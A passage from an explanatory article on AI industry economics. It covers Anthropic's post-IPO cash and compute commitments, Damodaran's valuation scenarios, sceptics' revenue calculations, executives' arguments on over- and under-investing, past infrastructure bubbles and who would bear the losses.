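If revenue instead never grew again, Anthropic would be about $214 billion short by the end of 2030. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September. The public share sale in November brought in over $93 billion once the banks running it had used their option to buy extra shares, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Is Heading for an End-of-the-Year Rally* (2026). Including the private placements but not the founders' own shares, Anthropic raised about $117 billion. It could just about pay for its compute until the end of 2030, with some $35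 billion left for four years of salaries and other costs. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for valuing companies, also thinks the cash gives Anthropic several years of breathing room. But Anthropic would have nothing left for its shareholders or for the commitments that fall after 2030.

Even flat revenue is not guaranteed. If Anthropic stopped training new models, customers would probably leave for better or cheaper ones. Damodaran says that some businesses moved to cheaper open models in the third quarter. The calculation therefore assumes that Anthropic keeps improving its products in ordinary ways.

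#### What the share price requires

Shareholders need much more. Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* sets out Damodaran's three cases for 2036:

| | Revenue in 2036 | Value of the shares today |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | $1.5 trillion | $4.04 trillion |
| Expected case | $1 trillion | $1.475 trillion |
| Worst case | $200 billion | −$373 billion |

A negative value means the company fails and the shares are worthless. In the worst case, Anthropic's sales still triple, but its profit margins fall to those of a cheap, mass-market service and compute stays expensive. Damodaran later cut his expected value to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and by 3 December they were trading at around $121, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*.

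Damodaran's expected case requires Anthropic's revenue to grow to about 15 times its present level. He thinks this is possible because he expects the best models to replace highly paid office workers and create a market of at least $5 trillion, about a tenth of what the world's workers earn. AI could generate that much revenue without meeting any of the stricter definitions of AGI, but it would have to do far more than help programmers. The first premise is therefore false for Anthropic's current sales but much closer to true for its share price.

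#### The sceptics' calculations

The consulting firm Bain did a similar calculation for the whole industry in September 2025. It expected companies to be spending $500 billion a year on AI data centres by 2030. Bain assumed that cloud companies can sustain capital expenditure of about a quarter of their revenue, so they would need $2 trillion in annual revenue to support that spending. It estimated that revenue would be $800 billion short even if customers moved their own computing to the cloud and reinvested everything AI saved them. The four largest spenders' plans for 2026 already total more than $500 billion, though not all of that is for AI.

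JPMorgan's analysts calculated in November 2025 that giving investors a 10% return on the AI spending they expected by 2030 would take about $650 billion of extra revenue every year, indefinitely. They compared this to charging every iPhone user nearly $35 a month. OpenAI told investors in October that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, according to The Paypers. Adding Anthropic's sales at their third-quarter rate brings the total to about $118 billion a year, or 18% of the $650 billion. The true share is higher because Google, Microsoft and others also sell AI, but the industry is still far short of that amount.

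Citing OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, Investor.bg's *Приходите на OpenAI са надхвърлили 20 млрд. долара през 2025 г* reports that the company's computing capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $6 billion to over $20 billion. Friar presented this as evidence that revenue follows compute. In both years, revenue was roughly $10 billion per gigawatt. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has put the cost of building a gigawatt of capacity at $50–60 billion, so at that rate five years of revenue would barely cover construction, before the costs of electricity and staff.

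Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.70 in the third because of expensive short-term compute. If this ratio improves further, sceptical calculations that treat it as fixed will be too pessimistic.

Customers may be the weaker point. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in October 2026 that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Yet Anthropic's existing customers are spending about nine times as much as they did a year ago, which is odd if Slok is right. They may see benefits that his figures don't include, or they may be experimenting and eventually cut their budgets. Anthropic has promised to buy compute from suppliers for ten years, but many of its customers have no long-term contract and can leave at any time.

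### Altman on OpenAI's commitments

Around the start of November 2025, Brad Gerstner, an OpenAI investor, asked Altman on a podcast how the company could commit to spending $1.4 trillion when its reported revenue was $13 billion. Altman answered that revenue was well above that and offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares.

The leaked accounts later put revenue for 2025 at $13.07 billion. Gerstner was right about the year, and Altman was right only if he meant the run rate, which was rising fast. The offer of a buyer also doesn't answer the question, because Gerstner would get his money back but the buyer would then be waiting for OpenAI to earn it. Relying on a buyer is speculation in the second sense, where the return depends on what the next investor will pay.

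A few days later Altman gave a better answer in a post on X. He expected a revenue run rate above $20 billion by the end of the year and "hundreds of billions" by 2030, and said the $1.4 trillion was spread over eight years. He listed new businesses that might bring in money, including devices, robots and renting out compute. He thought OpenAI was more likely to have too little computing power than too much, and that too little would do more damage.

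Altman has been right about revenue so far. If OpenAI reaches its forecast of $105 billion in revenue in 2027, it would then need to grow by only 24% a year to reach $200 billion in 2030. But spending $1.4 trillion over eight years would average $175 billion a year, and OpenAI has already burned far more cash than it expected. It has also treated the total as flexible, and CNBC reported in February 2026 that it was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. This flexibility makes the plan less reckless than it sounded, but it also means that the $1.4 trillion was partly an ambition when Altman called it a commitment.

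Gerstner has become more selective. WGCU reports that in November 2026 he recommended Anthropic's shares but said his firm had reduced its holdings in the companies that build AI infrastructure.

### Zuckerberg and Pichai on spending too little

In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told analysts that the risk of under-investing in AI was "dramatically greater" than the risk of over-investing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made the same argument in September 2025. He said misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but a company that built too slowly could miss the most important technology in history if superintelligence came early.

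Their argument has a simple form. Let *O* be the loss from building too much and *U* the loss from being left behind, and let *p* be the chance that the extra capacity turns out to matter. Building makes sense if

*p* > *O* / (*O* + *U*)

If *O* is $200 billion and *U* is $1 trillion, *p* has to be only 17%. The reasoning is valid, but the answer depends almost entirely on *U*, the amount Meta would lose by being late to superintelligence, which nobody can measure. Zuckerberg's version of the argument also depends on AGI far more than Anthropic's current business does, because Meta had no large cloud business that could rent out spare capacity.

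Pichai's fallback was better, that Google could use the machines for its other products. The argument can still be sound for each company but bad for all of them together, because if four companies each build enough to win, at least some will be left with capacity they don't need. Pichai seems to accept this. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reports that in November 2025 he acknowledged "elements of irrationality" in the boom and warned that a correction could hurt even the largest companies.

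### Amodei on not buying more

In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei the opposite question: if he really expects a country of geniuses in a data centre within a few years, shouldn't he be buying every chip he can get?

Amodei replied that he has to order compute a year or two before he knows how much revenue Anthropic will have. If he ordered $1 trillion worth for a single year and revenue came to $800 billion, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. Even if he is right about the technology, customers may take longer than he expects to adopt it, so a forecast wrong by only a year could ruin the company. Two months earlier, he had complained that some competitors were taking too much risk.

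Amodei's reply is the most convincing, because he admits that he could be wrong about the date and says what that would cost him. It also counts against the idea that the laboratories simply assume success. But Anthropic has since taken on much larger purchase commitments, which grew from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion in September 2026, excluding leases.

The next year looks safe by his own test, because the $69.8 billion due is about equal to Anthropic's current rate of sales and the company has plenty of cash. From late 2027, its ability to pay depends on growth. Damodaran counts the leases as nearly $500 billion of debt. In Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*, he says that young companies that don't make money shouldn't borrow.

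### Bubbles that leave something useful

Some investors accept that AI may be a bubble but are not very concerned. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told a conference in Turin in October 2025 that AI was an "industrial" bubble rather than a banking one, and that society would keep the inventions after investors lost their money. The venture capitalist William Janeway has long argued, more carefully, that bubbles have paid for networks that no prudent investor would have funded.

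British railways are the usual example of a speculative investment that left useful infrastructure behind. In the 1840s investors paid for thousands of miles of track. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, but the trains kept running. In the late 1990s American telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, most of which was unused when the market crashed. Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and a buyer later took control of it for $250 million. Cheap fibre then helped make online video possible.

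William Quinn, a historian of finance at Queen's University Belfast, agrees with part of this. He and John Turner argue in their 2020 book *Boom and Bust* that some technology bubbles were useful because they funded innovations that more cautious markets would have neglected. They found that banks had financed the most destructive bubbles, such as the one in American housing before 2008. By that standard, the share of AI investment that comes from lenders matters most, and it has been growing.

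A bubble can also produce worse infrastructure than would have been built without it. Rival railway companies in Britain built competing lines between the same towns, and the economic historian Mark Casson has estimated that 13,000 miles of well-planned track could have replaced the country's 20,000.

AI chips also have a shorter useful life than railways or cables. A cable laid in 1999 can still carry data, and engineers have greatly increased its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. AI chips make up more than half the cost of a new data centre, and newer chips soon do the same work with less electricity. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before 2008, thinks AI chips have a useful life of two or three years and that the cloud companies are overstating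 their profits.

If investors pulled out in 2028, they would leave behind buildings, power connections and trained engineers, but many of the chips would be nearly worthless by the time someone found a new use for them. There is no sign of a glut now, and Anthropic paid extra for compute in the third quarter because it couldn't find enough. But before their own glut, the telecom companies were also sure that demand was growing faster than they could build.

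### Who would bear the losses

Friar suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's loans, which caused an uproar, and she quickly withdrew the suggestion. In response, Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI should fail if it got things wrong, and that taxpayers should not rescue it. But even without a government rescue, most of the loss would fall on other people.

Anthropic's shareholders have little say in how it spends their money, because the founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes. Many shareholders won't have chosen to invest in the company, because they are ordinary savers whose pensions hold funds that automatically track a share index. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that such funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of 2026.

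A venture capitalist told Observer that Anthropic's suppliers were the "biggest guaranteed winners", because Anthropic has to pay them whether or not it uses what it ordered, but it couldn't honour that guarantee if it went bankrupt. Damodaran warns in Asianet Newsable's *‘Dean Of Valuation’ Aswath Damodaran Trims His Anthropic IPO View* that if Anthropic's revenue falls short, the damage will spread to companies that depend on it. Some of those companies are also its investors. Amazon, for example, would lose both a customer and an investment if AI sales disappointed. It has put $13 billion into Anthropic and may lend it up to $15 billion more, while Anthropic has promised to spend $110 billion with Amazon.

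Suppliers also rely on lenders. capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom's shareholders could end up covering most of that debt. Friar says that OpenAI keeps its own balance sheet "light" by working with partners instead of owning data centres, and by signing flexible contracts. This protects OpenAI but leaves the data centres on someone else's balance sheet.

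People with no stake in AI could pay through their electricity bills. If a utility builds power stations and lines for a data centre that closes early, it may try to recover the cost from its other customers. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centres need. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), the company is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centres.
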